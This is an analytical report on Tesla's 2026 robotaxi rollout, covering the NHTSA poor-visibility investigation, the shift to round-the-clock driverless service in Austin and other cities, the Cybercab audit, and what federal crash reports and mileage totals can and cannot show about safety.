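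Since 17 October 2024, NHTSA has been examining how Tesla's cameras perform in poor visibility. It began with four reported crashes of cars running FSD and had identified nine, one of them fatal, when it finished the preliminary stage on 18 March 2026, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

NHTSA is more concerned with whether the car detects poor visibility than with the poor visibility itself. When Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras can't see properly and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software did not detect common conditions such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

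Tesla began work on an improved version on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to the agency. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine cases. Tesla also told NHTSA that gaps in its data kept it from identifying all such crashes consistently, so there may have been more.

In March, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it decides whether to seek a recall. Its notice opening the analysis (2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and adds six recent incidents for study.

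NHTSA's investigation now covers photon counting, which Tesla said in April 2025 had eliminated the loss of camera performance in glare. In a letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asked for the test results behind the feature and a list of the cars and software versions that have it. It also asked whether photon counting would have helped in each crash. Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA wrote appeared particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a system without radar. Electrek (2026) connected the document with Tesla's decision to remove radar in May 2021. The title suggests that Tesla saw a safety benefit in radar, but the document isn't public, so it may describe a single test or a position that Tesla later abandoned.

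Tesla asked for more time on eight of the 24 requests, including parts of the requests about photon counting and the radar document. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for these from 12 August to 23 September. The investigation was still open in early October.

The investigation overlaps less with the pet problem than Potter suggested in writing that it "overlaps directly". NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions the car cannot clear, such as glare, fog or dust, and notes that headlights may clear ordinary darkness. When it asked Tesla how far the system can detect objects, it listed clear and well-lit conditions, fog, smoke and glare, but not night. The investigation covers the FSD that owners supervise, not the robotaxi service, although the two share cameras and much of their software. For Tesla's evening rides in Austin,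 its findings on glare would matter most in the hour before sunset and when other cars' headlights shine into the cameras.

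## June to December 2026: shorter hours, then round-the-clock service

In August 2026, three months after the evening rides began, Tesla moved its closing time in Austin from 2 a.m. to 10 p.m. It took the last monitors out of its Austin cars in about the same week, so the shorter hours may not have been a retreat. By mid-November its driverless cars were running all night in eight cities.

### The last monitored rides in Austin

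Some accounts date the end of monitored rides to June. Basenor wrote that the Austin service had run entirely without safety drivers since 4 June, the day after Tesla opened the whole metropolitan area to unsupervised cars. The June date probably comes from misreading that change, which let driverless cars go anywhere in the area but didn't prevent Tesla from sending monitored cars to the same streets. S&P Global's *Tesla launches unsupervised robo-taxi operations across Austin metro area in Texas* describes the change more carefully, as a launch of driverless service across the area.

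It seems to have done so for about two more months. A 21 July list of Tesla's markets still showed both monitored and unsupervised cars in Austin. On 7 August the Whole Mars Catalog account on X complained that getting a supervised car after booking a driverless one was a "major buzzkill". Customers in the Bay Area always get a driver, so the complaint makes sense only if some customers elsewhere were still getting monitors.

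The best evidence comes from Ethan McKanna of Robotaxi Tracker, who told The Verge in August that monitored rides had apparently stopped a couple of weeks earlier. Bonk (2026) reported the change on 20 August in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, and two weeks before that is about 6 August. "A couple of weeks" is imprecise, and a few monitored rides could have gone unreported, but early August is much more likely than June.

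### Why Tesla closed earlier

The Whole Mars Catalog post of 7 August also gave the new hours, 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. This cut service to 16 hours a day, from the 20 that Tesla had offered since September 2025. Tesla did not formally explain the change. Basenor suggested that many late rides still had monitors, and that Tesla would rather close early than send a monitored car to someone who expected one without a monitor.

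The timing supports this explanation, since the monitored rides disappeared from Austin in about the same week. If the unsupervised cars already stopped around 10 p.m., Tesla had no cars left for the later hours once it withdrew the monitors. Musk's October remark about pets also suggests Tesla wasn't yet comfortable running the cars late at night with nobody on board.

Basenor added that Tesla may have wanted to offer the same experience in Texas and California. This argument is weak because California rides had a driver at all hours, and closing earlier would not change that.

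The hours in other cities are harder to explain. By early September Tesla ran the same 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. schedule in all six of its driverless cities, according to the Chinese technology news report *特斯拉：预计将于下月实现Robotaxi 24小时全天候运营* (IT之家, 2026). No monitored cars had been reported in Dallas or Houston, so a wish to avoid monitored rides can't explain the 10 p.m. close there. Tesla may have preferred a single timetable, or it may have doubted how well its software drove late at night in every city. The new schedule cut driverless hours in Dallas if cars there had previously run past 10 p.m., but nobody has reported how late they ran.

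In Austin, shorter hours could still mean more driverless driving. Suppose that in July the city had 30 driverless cars working 16 hours a day and 24 monitored cars working 20. Each group would provide 480 car-hours a day, or 960 in total. If Tesla then removed all the monitors and ended service at 10 p.m., 54 driverless cars would provide 864 car-hours. Total car-hours would fall by 10%, while driverless car-hours would rise by 80%. Even if the original 30 driverless cars had been running 20 hours a day, until 2 a.m., driverless car-hours would still have grown from 600 to 864, or by 44%.

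The total of 54 is the number of unsupervised cars that McKanna identified in Austin in August, but the split between the two groups is invented. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi in 2026* (2026) reports that on 26 August Tesla's Robotaxi account called the unsupervised fleet "a lot bigger" but gave no number. Tesla had also changed how it distributed and routed the cars, to shorten waits.

The same article called the 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. schedule an extension, although Basenor had reported it as a cut 19 days earlier and customers could no longer get a ride home at midnight. It could have been an extension for driverless rides alone, if those had previously ended before 10 p.m. More likely, Basenor was repeating the upbeat tone of the posts it relied on.

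### The Cybercab enters service

Tesla gave the first public Cybercab rides on Austin's roads on the evening of 3 September, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi下月冲24小时* (AI唱反调, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. By then, Tesla had registered 45 Cybercabs and 375 Model Ys in Texas.

The Cybercab made it harder for Tesla to go back to monitored evenings. Tesla can put an employee back behind the wheel of a Model Y if the software does badly after dark. A Cybercab has no wheel or pedals, so a monitor could do little more than press a stop button, and would take up one of the two seats. Many passengers may also be wary of a car that nobody on board can drive. The Texas Tribune (2026) cited a February Pew Research Center survey in which seven in ten US adults were "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in a driverless car.

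The Cybercab also started with tighter limits than the Model Y. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* that one passenger's ten-minute trip to the Domain, a shopping district in north Austin, became a 70-minute detour because the car could not use highways. Unsupervised Model Ys had been allowed on Interstate 35 since June. Tesla was therefore loosening the limits for each type of car separately, so the service a rider got in Austin depended on which car arrived.

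NHTSA opened an audit of the Cybercab on the day of the launch. The agency wanted to know on what grounds Tesla had certified that the car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and controls. Regulators wrote many of these rules assuming a human driver, and a company can ask for an exemption.

It sent Tesla 21 requests, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), a Tencent report on Tesla's quarterly results. Tesla asked for more time to answer and got 30 days, which moved the deadline to 30 October. The audit concerns the car's equipment, so a favorable outcome would be little evidence of how well the Cybercab drives at night. The audit could still end the night service for most of the fleet if it goes against Tesla, because Tesla later registered far more Cybercabs than Model Ys in Texas.

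### Elluswamy's forecast and FSD version 15

The day after the launch, a user on X asked for Cybercab rides late at night. Ashok Elluswamy replied that 24-hour service would come in the "next month or so", once Tesla had integrated the next piece of technology planned for version 15 of its driving software. IT之家 noted that he did not name that piece or say whether the longer hours would start with the Cybercab, the Model Y or both. He also did not list any cities.

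AI唱反调 reported that version 15 has about 10 billion parameters, ten times as many as version 14. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned. Tesla divided the work on version 15 into seven parallel tracks and merges each into the main software when it is ready. About 40% of the work was already in the robotaxi fleet in early September, and Elluswamy had confirmed in July that the cars were running early builds.

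Version 15 therefore reached the robotaxis in stages. Elluswamy's forecast depended on one more stage. AI唱反调 wrote that Tesla has to reach a certain level of confidence in each track's safety before merging it, but Tesla has not published that level or the tests behind it.

A larger network could plausibly help at night because it can learn finer distinctions, such as between a gray cat and an oil stain, if its training includes enough examples of animals in the dark. But a larger network generally requires the car's computer to do more arithmetic for every frame. If that added a tenth of a second to the car's reaction time, its stopping distance at 40 mph would grow by about 1.8 meters. Without test results, a higher number of parameters is weak evidence of better night driving.

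Tesla also had a financial reason to run all night. AI唱反调 calculated that going from 16 hours a day to 24 adds 50% to a car's theoretical capacity. The real gain is smaller because fewer people want rides at 4 a.m. and a car that works all night can't charge during those hours.

Charging should be manageable for the Cybercab. Basenor gives its range as 418 miles before the usual adjustment for real driving conditions. If that adjustment cuts the range by 30%, the car could travel about 290 miles, or 19 hours at an average of 15 mph. It would need roughly one full charge a day even if it never stopped for passengers. AI唱反调 reports that Tesla had begun charging robotaxis overnight at its public stations, which are quietest then, and was building separate stations for the fleet.

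### From 10 p.m. to all night in 40 days

Tesla extended its Austin hours three times in October but did not start 24-hour service that month. It moved closing time to 11 p.m. on 3 October and to midnight by 17 October, according to *Tesla estende Cybercab até meia-noite em Austin* (Rockweew, 2026), an article on the Brazilian technology site TecStudio. The article put the fleet at 300 cars.

The next step appeared in the app on 22 October. David Moss, who had taken 42 monitored rides in a row in January, posted a screenshot that gave 1 a.m. as the time of the last call and warned that only nearby destinations were available. Rockweew (2026), in *Tesla leva robô-táxi ao autódromo de Austin para o GP de F1*, took this to mean customers could make only short trips in the last hour. Short trips let Tesla bring its cars back soon after closing and keep them off longer routes late at night, but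 the screenshot doesn't show which of these mattered to Tesla.

Tesla added the Circuit of the Americas, a racetrack southeast of the city, to the service area just before that weekend's Formula 1 race. But when Moss searched for destinations there that night, the app marked them as blocked. It was unclear whether the late-night limit or a rule for the track had blocked them.

On 21 October, Elluswamy told investors that the service would run until 2 a.m. "very soon" and around the clock by the end of 2026. Tesla switched all eight of its driverless markets to 24-hour service on 12 November, ahead of that year-end forecast. The switch came about two weeks after the end of October, the month Elluswamy had named in September, which was a small delay compared with those of Tesla's earlier robotaxi forecasts.

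The table shows how much of each day's service fell between sunset and sunrise. The sun times are calculated for Austin and rounded to five minutes.

| Date in 2026 | Service hours | Sunset | Sunrise | Service between sunset and sunrise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early August, before the cut | 6 a.m. to 2 a.m. | 8:20 p.m. | 6:55 a.m. | 6 h 35 min |
| 7 August | 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. | 8:20 p.m. | 6:55 a.m. | 2 h 35 min |
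| Just before 3 October | 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. | 7:15 p.m. | 7:25 a.m. | 4 h 10 min |
| 3 October | 6 a.m. to 11 p.m. | 7:15 p.m. | 7:25 a.m. | 5 h 10 min |
| 17 October | 6 a.m. to midnight | 7:00 p.m. | 7:35 a.m. | 6 h 35 min |
| 22 October | 6 a.m. to 1 a.m. | 6:55 p.m. | 7:40 a.m. | 7 h 45 min |
| 12 November | 24 hours | 5:35 p.m. | 6:55 a.m. | 13 h 20 min |

Between August and the start of October, the cars' time in the dark grew by more than an hour and a half a day as the days shortened, although Tesla had not changed the schedule. Some of the added darkness was in the morning. When Musk wrote about gray kittens on 3 October, service was starting almost an hour and a half before sunrise, and cats are as hard to see at 6:30 a.m. as at 10:30 p.m. Evidently, Tesla either accepted some driving in the dark but limited the amount, or had other reasons for ending service in the evening.

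By 17 October the driverless cars were in service for as many dark hours as the mixed fleet had been before the August cut. The last extension, on 12 November, was much larger than the earlier ones and put the cars on the road at 2 a.m., when Austin's bars close and more people cross the street drunk. Tesla's monitored cars had stopped running at about 2 a.m., so the company had far less experience with passengers between 2 and 6 a.m. than in the evening.

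It is unclear what Tesla had solved in the 40 days since Musk named pets as the main obstacle. Replacing the 11 p.m. closing time with 24-hour service gave the cars about 2.6 times as many dark hours in which to operate. If each car worked all of them and the risk to animals per dark hour was constant through the night, the software would have had to cut that risk by about 60% to keep the number of animals hit per car the same. Musk never gave a target for how rarely a car should fail to detect an animal. The software may have improved that much, or Tesla may have decided to accept the remaining risk.

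Version 15's role is just as uncertain. It began to reach some owners' cars in late November, about two weeks after the robotaxis started running all night. The robotaxis may have received the piece Elluswamy was waiting for before the owners did. This is the most likely explanation, since the robotaxis had been running early builds since at least July, but it is based on the order of events and one reply on X.

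The next table lists Austin's service hours since the launch, based on reports from Teslarati, Basenor, Potter and Rockweew. It uses a 2 a.m. closing time before August, although Robotaxi Tracker reports that Austin first switched to 24-hour service in December 2025.

| From | Monitored rides | Rides without a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2025 | 6 a.m. to midnight | None |
| Mid-September 2025 | 6 a.m. to 2 a.m. | None |
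| 22 January 2026 | 6 a.m. to 2 a.m. | Until mid-afternoon (start of this limit unknown) |
| 4 May 2026 | 6 a.m. to 2 a.m. | Into the evening, probably until about 10 p.m. |
| About 7 August 2026 | Ended at about this time | 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. |
| 3 October 2026 | None | 6 a.m. to 11 p.m. |
| 17 October 2026 | None | 6 a.m. to midnight |
| 22 October 2026 | None | 6 a.m. to 1 a.m., nearby trips only in the last hour |
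| 12 November 2026 to early December | None | 24 hours |

### Cities, area and cars in December

In early December Tesla offered driverless rides in Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. Tesla had added Fort Worth and San Antonio in November. Kothari noted in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that Tesla's service in the San Francisco Bay Area still had a driver in every car. The Cybercab began carrying passengers in Dallas on 19 November, and Tesla planned to introduce it in Miami on 10 December.

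Tesla had still not opened in Las Vegas by December. Basenor reported that a Nevada permit of 21 August allowed up to 5,000 robotaxis over 12 months, but The Next Web had put the approved number at 10. The larger figure may be a maximum that Tesla can reach only in stages.

Austin's service area had grown to roughly 690 square miles. On 2 December, Tesla announced that it was extending the area to the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

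The path to that figure is less certain than it seemed in June. Basenor, citing Sawyer Merritt, reported an expansion to about 288 square miles on 31 August and called it the first in ten months. That conflicts with the June figure of at least 486 square miles, which came from a report that the zone had more than doubled. Both reports would make sense if Tesla had left the outer boundary nearly unchanged in June and opened the whole area inside it to driverless cars for the first time. In that case, only the driverless zone more than doubled, and waits after June grew less than a doubling of the whole area would suggest.

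A map can also overstate where the cars go. In late October, Tesla enlarged its Houston zone into the shape of a rocket but had only 34 cars to serve it, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*. In *Tesla’s rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly ‘fake’*, Lambert (2026) reported that McKanna said the map included places downtown that the cars would not serve, and that the app quoted 40 minutes for a two-block trip. The zone covers about 254 square miles, which leaves one car for every 7.5 square miles. Round-the-clock service is of little use if riders have to wait half an hour for a car.

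Counts of the fleet differ widely because registering a robotaxi in Texas only authorizes it to run. In early September, Tesla had 420 robotaxis registered in the state. AI唱反调 reported that tracking data cited by CNBC put the number able to run unsupervised at about 200, and that a community estimate put the number active across the country at about 85. By those figures, no more than about one in five registered cars was carrying passengers.

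| Date in 2026 | Registered in Texas | Other counts |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 42 | 20 driverless cars seen in Texas in a week |
| Early September | 420 | About 85 active nationwide |
| Mid- to late October | 811 | 300 in the fleet |
| Early December | 1,958 | More than 1,300 in the fleet, all cities |

The December figure of more than 1,300 comes from Robotaxi Tracker, as Kothari reported. Even if all those cars were in Texas, the count would omit about a third of the state's registered robotaxis. Some are in other states, so the real gap is probably larger, although the tracker also misses cars. Tesla passed Waymo in Texas registrations on 10 November, by 1,302 to 1,297. Registrations don't measure how many rides each company gave, since a car parked in a Tesla lot counts as much as one that works all day.

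Even so, the service grew from a few dozen driverless cars in August to many hundreds by December, and Tesla added most of them before version 15 began to reach owners. In April Musk had cited the coming software as a reason not to deploy at very large scale. Perhaps the parts of version 15 already in the robotaxis provided most of the safety benefit he expected, or perhaps Tesla didn't consider a thousand cars a very large scale. Otherwise, Tesla had relaxed the rule it had given investors as its reason for growing slowly.

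Cybercabs made up 1,224 of the 1,958 registered cars, or 63%, up from 11% in early September. If NHTSA finds that the Cybercab does not meet the safety standards, Tesla may have to modify the cars or seek an exemption, and could be unable to use most of its Texas fleet in the meantime.

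## What the crash reports and mileage figures show

Tesla reported 43 robotaxi crashes to NHTSA between July 2025 and September 2026, 24 of them with no employee in the car. The count comes from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), published in a newsletter that is critical of Tesla but uses NHTSA's own data. Most of the crashes with published details were slow and minor. The reports and Tesla's mileage totals are enough to roughly estimate a crash rate for the driverless cars, but not a separate rate for driving after dark.

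### What Tesla has to report

NHTSA collects crash reports under a Standing General Order it first issued in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025, six days before Tesla launched the Austin service. It applies to crashes on public roads if the automated driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before impact to the end of the crash.

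Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. They must report lesser crashes by the 15th of the next month if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, they still have to report a crash if their car hit something, such as a pole, or was the only vehicle involved. They may not have to report one in which another driver bumps their robotaxi at a red light.

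A company must report a crash if someone alleges an injury, even if it hasn't verified the allegation. Late or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day. Tesla also gets data directly from its cars, so it probably misses few crashes.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* notes that companies don't have to disclose how many cars they run or how far those cars drive. The agency publishes the month and year of each crash but not the day, and it doesn't adjust crash counts for mileage. Anyone who wants to calculate a crash rate has to get the mileage from another source, usually Tesla's announcements.

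A company may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written narrative of the crash. For most of the service's first year, Tesla withheld every robotaxi narrative. It argued that competitors could use them to judge its progress. Tesla was the only operator of automated cars to withhold every narrative, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*.

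In May 2026 Tesla filed new versions of all 17 reports with the narratives unredacted. It may not have done the same for crashes involving customers' own cars. In a letter to NHTSA on 16 June, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal still complained that Tesla regularly redacted the details of crashes involving FSD.

### The 17 crashes with a monitor on board

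The 17 reports cover July 2025 to March 2026. All involve a Model Y in Austin with a safety monitor on board, so none is about the few unsupervised cars that had been running since January. The table groups the crashes by cause, based on the narratives Electrek reproduced.

| What happened | Crashes | Tesla's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the stopped or creeping Tesla | 7 | 0 to 2 mph |
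| Another car reversed into the moving Tesla | 1 | 6 mph |
| A dog ran into the Tesla's path | 1 | 27 mph |
| Tesla hit a stationary object under its own software | 6 | 1 to 18 mph |
| Tesla hit a stationary object under a remote operator | 2 | 8 to 9 mph |

The average speed was 5.9 mph, according to EVwire. Thirteen crashes caused only property damage and two caused no reported injury. The other two caused minor injuries. In the worse one, the Tesla was moving forward at 2 mph in a right-turn lane when an SUV hit it from behind. The monitor later reported pain and sought a medical evaluation.

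Electrek concluded that most of the crashes were not the software's fault, and the narratives support this. But Tesla is also responsible for its remote operators, and in eight of the 17 cases its car hit something that wasn't moving, such as a metal chain at the entrance to a parking lot, a trailer hitch sticking out into the street, an electrical pole or a parked tow truck. In one case, the car had a puncture, and the flat tire then touched a curb as the car pulled over.

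Electrek suspects that ultrasonic sensors and radar could have helped. That is plausible for the pole, which the car backed into at 1 mph, because ultrasonic parking sensors are made for such situations. But extra sensors don't solve the whole problem. Waymo had to recall more than 1,200 cars in 2025 because their software let them run into chains, gates and other barriers, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*.

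The crash narratives don't include the time of day. Monitored cars ran until 2 a.m. for most of this period, so some of the crashes may have happened in the dark. A chain or a hitch is harder to see at night, but that doesn't show the cars hit them at night.

The fastest of the 17 collisions involved a dog. In September 2025, a robotaxi was approaching a green light in the center lane at 27 mph when a dog ran into the intersection from the right. The car slowed and steered left, but the dog ran toward it and struck the underside of the front right bumper. The impact pushed the dog into the path of a van. People later saw the dog running away.

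The car evidently detected the dog, because it braked and steered. So the collision is weak evidence about the trouble with pets at night that Musk described a year later.

### Crashes under remote control

The narratives released in May 2026 showed that remote operators were driving in two of the crashes. In July 2025, a robotaxi stopped on the right side of a street and would not move forward, so the safety monitor asked for support. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove up a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph, according to Electrek (2026). The car was carrying no passengers, but someone, presumably the monitor, had a minor injury that did not need hospital treatment.

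In January 2026, a monitor asked for navigation help while the car was stopped. The remote operator took over and drove straight into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph, scraping the front-left fender and tire. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places a monitor behind the wheel in both crashes. That may be wrong for the first crash, since Tesla's monitors normally rode in the passenger seat in July 2025.

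Both cars were moving slower than the 10 mph limit that Tesla described to Senator Markey for remote driving. The limit probably kept the damage small, but neither it nor the employee in each car stopped the remote operators from hitting large fixed objects. An unsupervised ride would have no employee on board to try to prevent a crash.

A third crash followed in Houston. Electrek reported on 20 July that Tesla's report of it was the first of the company's 22 to that point to list a remote operator in the driver field. By November, Motorhead had counted five crashes in which a remote operator had taken over. In four of them the car had stopped or could not proceed before the takeover, and the fifth narrative gives no reason for it. Two of the five reports mention the operator only in the narrative, so while Tesla withheld the narratives, the public file did not show that a person had been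 driving in those two crashes.

More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, contain no case of a remote operator driving, according to Motorhead. This fits Waymo's statement to Markey that it uses no remote drivers, and it is a real difference from Tesla. However, the five crashes don't show how risky Tesla's remote driving is. Loynds (2026) wrote in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that every takeover in the reports ended in a collision, but the reports cover only crashes. Tesla hasn't published the number of takeovers, so the five could be out of a hundred or many thousands.

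Motorhead also objected that Tesla reported its driving system as "verified engaged" in all five crashes, although a person was driving. The 30-second rule may explain this, because a crash counts if the software was engaged shortly before it. But if a remote operator has been driving for more than 30 seconds with the software switched off, Tesla may not have to report a crash. At 10 mph, a car travels about 134 meters in that time.

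### One crash per 55,000 miles

In January 2026 Electrek estimated that the monitored robotaxis crashed about once every 55,000 miles, based on roughly 500,000 miles driven and the nine crashes that Tesla reported for July to November 2025. According to TechSpot, human drivers in the US have one police-reported crash about every 500,000 miles, or one crash about every 200,000 miles when unreported crashes are included. On those figures, the robotaxis' crash rate was nine times the human rate for police-reported crashes and nearly four times the rate that includes unreported ones.

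Nine crashes is a small number, so the crash rate is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from one crash per 29,000 miles to one per 122,000. Even one crash per 122,000 miles is a higher rate than either figure for human drivers.

In February, Fortune (2026) updated the estimate to 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000 miles. It also used a figure from Tesla's safety reports of one minor collision per 229,000 miles for the average driver. At that rate, a human would have had three or four minor collisions over the same distance.

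These comparisons are unfair to Tesla in several ways. The federal file includes events that most people would never report, such as a pedicab clipping the mirror of a stopped car or a tire touching a curb at 2 mph. The robotaxis also drove mostly on city streets, where crashes are more frequent per mile than on highways, while the human averages include both. Fortune's mileage starts from paid miles, although at least three of the crashes happened with no passengers on board. Adding the empty miles would lower the crash rate.

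Other factors make the comparisons too favorable to Tesla. The safety monitors' job was to prevent crashes, and at least sometimes they did, as in the July 2025 incident with a locomotive. The cars were also new, stayed within a mapped area and stopped running in bad weather, while the figures for human drivers include drunk drivers, old cars and icy roads.

Over 800,000 miles, human drivers would have had about 1.6 police-reported crashes. If only two of Tesla's 14 crashes were serious enough for a police report, the robotaxis did about as well as people. If eight were, they crashed five times as often. Claims that the cars crashed nine times as often as human drivers are therefore probably exaggerated, but even matching human drivers would be a disappointing result for cars with an employee on board to stop them.

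### Crashes with nobody in front

On 22 July 2026, Ashok Elluswamy told investors that Tesla had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", as Compton reported, though NHTSA's order has no "notable" category. Motorhead found three driverless crashes in the agency's file for each of May, June and July, so six to nine had happened by the time Elluswamy spoke. That is one crash for every 42,000 to 63,000 miles, about the same rate as with monitors on board.

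"Notable" must therefore mean something narrower than "reportable". If Elluswamy meant that nobody had been seriously hurt, he may well have been right, though avoiding serious injury over so short a distance is a low standard. The Houston crash is harder to dismiss because a Tesla employee was driving the car remotely.

Motorhead counted nine driverless crashes in August and six in September. The table compares these counts with the distance driven, which is based on an assumed total of about 450,000 unsupervised miles by the end of July and Motorhead's figure of nearly 2 million through September. The July total is estimated from the growth around that time.

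| Period in 2026 | Driverless crashes | Unsupervised miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of July | 9 | About 450,000 | About 50,000 |
| August and September | 15 | About 1.5 million | About 100,000 |
| Whole period | 24 | Nearly 2 million | About 80,000 |

In Motorhead's figures, monthly crashes involving the driverless cars doubled or tripled after July, but the distance they drove grew even more, so crashes per mile fell. Motorhead nevertheless claims in its headline that the robotaxis became less safe, and states in its article that crashes grew faster than miles. The crash counts are small, so luck could explain part of the improvement, and Tesla may still add late reports.

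The crash rate for the whole period is also somewhat lower than the one crash per 57,000 miles that Fortune calculated for monitored cars, so there is no sign that removing the monitors made crashes more frequent. But Tesla also updated the software and opened in new cities, so the comparison doesn't show that the monitors were useless.

Motorhead didn't divide the 24 crashes by city or time of day. Most of what is known about Austin comes from reports on the Cybercab, which had eight crashes by mid-November, according to Loynds. Four involved driverless cars, all in Austin. One car hit a pothole at 5 mph, another drove across a sidewalk and off the curb at 3 mph, and other drivers hit the remaining two. The other four Cybercabs had a steering wheel and a human supervisor, and they crashed in Austin and three other cities. The five Cybercab crashes in Austin and the 17 earlier crashes there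 bring the city's total to at least 22.

The driverless crashes have caused few known injuries. Motorhead counted one that sent someone to hospital, but there may have been two. Loynds describes a 5 mph crash in Austin, probably the one with the pothole, that caused a minor injury and led to a hospital visit. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists another in Dallas in September, when a Model Y with two riders hit a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph. One rider claimed to have sought medical care.

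Potholes matter for evening service because they are low, dark and hard to see without good light. If either crash happened at night, it would be weak evidence about how well the cameras work in the dark, but neither account gives the time.

In their June letter, Markey and Blumenthal criticized how Tesla compares FSD in customers' cars with human drivers. Tesla counted its own crashes in which an airbag deployed but compared them with human crashes in which a vehicle was towed, which include many milder ones. It also compared its fairly new cars with the whole US fleet, which is much older. And it counts a crash against FSD only if the software was active within five seconds of the impact, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds.

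The senators were writing about cars with an owner at the wheel. Some of their criticisms matter less for a robotaxi, because no driver can switch the software off just before a crash. But the choice of human baseline would distort robotaxi comparisons just as much.

### How much the mileage can prove

James (2026) reported in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that Tesla's total unsupervised mileage grew from 380,000 miles in late July to 1 million on 3 September, the day of the Cybercab launch. By 21 October it had passed 3.3 million. The total grew by about 17% to 19% a week, partly because of more cars and partly because of longer hours.

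If a fleet drives *N* miles without a serious crash, its true rate of serious crashes is unlikely to be higher than 3/*N* per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It assumes that serious crashes happen at random at a rate of *r* per mile, so the chance of having none in *N* miles is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3.

If Tesla's cars drive 380,000 miles without a notable incident, the 95% upper limit on their incident rate is one per 127,000 miles. Cars averaging one incident every 130,000 miles would still have about a 5% chance of driving that far without any. To show with the same confidence that a certain kind of crash happens less than once per 500,000 miles, Tesla needs 1.5 million miles without one.

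Evening driving needs a separate count because a car that is safe at noon can be dangerous at 10 p.m. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that a quarter of the miles were driven after dark and that no notable incident occurred at any point. Tesla claimed that there were no notable incidents only for the July total.

| Date in 2026 | Unsupervised miles | Worst rate not ruled out | Miles after dark | Worst rate after dark not ruled out |
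|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 380,000 | 1 per 127,000 | 95,000 | 1 per 32,000 |
| 3 September | 1 million | 1 per 333,000 | 250,000 | 1 per 83,000 |
| 21 October | 3.3 million | 1 per 1.1 million | 825,000 | 1 per 275,000 |

If a quarter of Tesla's miles were driven at night, it would need 6 million miles in total to show fewer than one event per 500,000 miles at night. Tesla did not split any of its announced totals between day and night. James noted that it had not broken down the 1 million miles by city either.

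A quarter is probably too high an estimate for the share of miles driven in the dark in July. The Austin cars had been driving unsupervised in the evening only since May, and because service ended at 10 p.m., they ran for less than two hours a day after sunset. If an eighth of the miles were driven in the dark, the July total was too small to rule out a rate as high as one notable incident per 16,000 miles of night driving. The share then rose as the days got shorter and service hours got longer, so Tesla is now gathering evidence about night driving much faster than in the summer.

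The rule of three applies only when the count is zero. The count of reportable crashes was never zero after April, so the crash rate itself is a better guide for those. One event raises the limit from 3/*N* to about 4.7/*N*. If one person went to hospital in the nearly 2 million driverless miles through September, as Motorhead counted, the highest rate consistent with that record is about one such injury per 410,000 miles. The calculation treats all miles as equally risky, although Tesla kept changing the software and the streets it served.

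US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so a company needs roughly 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars do better. Tesla's robotaxis have driven far fewer miles than that, so their record can't yet support any safety claim about deaths.

On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari pointed out that Tesla did not say whether the total includes supervised rides or testing before the launch. Tesla has also called monitored rides "autonomous", so the term does not rule them out.

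Nearly all of the 10 million could be unsupervised, which would take growth of about 20% a week from the October figure, only slightly faster than in the preceding weeks. It could just as easily include supervised rides in the Bay Area. Until Tesla says what the total includes, it shouldn't be added to the unsupervised totals or used to calculate a driverless crash rate.

### What Waymo's record adds

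Waymo had driven more than 200 million autonomous miles by August, according to Kothari. If a certain kind of crash had never happened in that distance, the rule of three would put the rate of such crashes below one per 67 million miles. Even if only a tenth of the driving had been after dark, Waymo would have driven 20 million miles at night, six times Tesla's unsupervised total in October.

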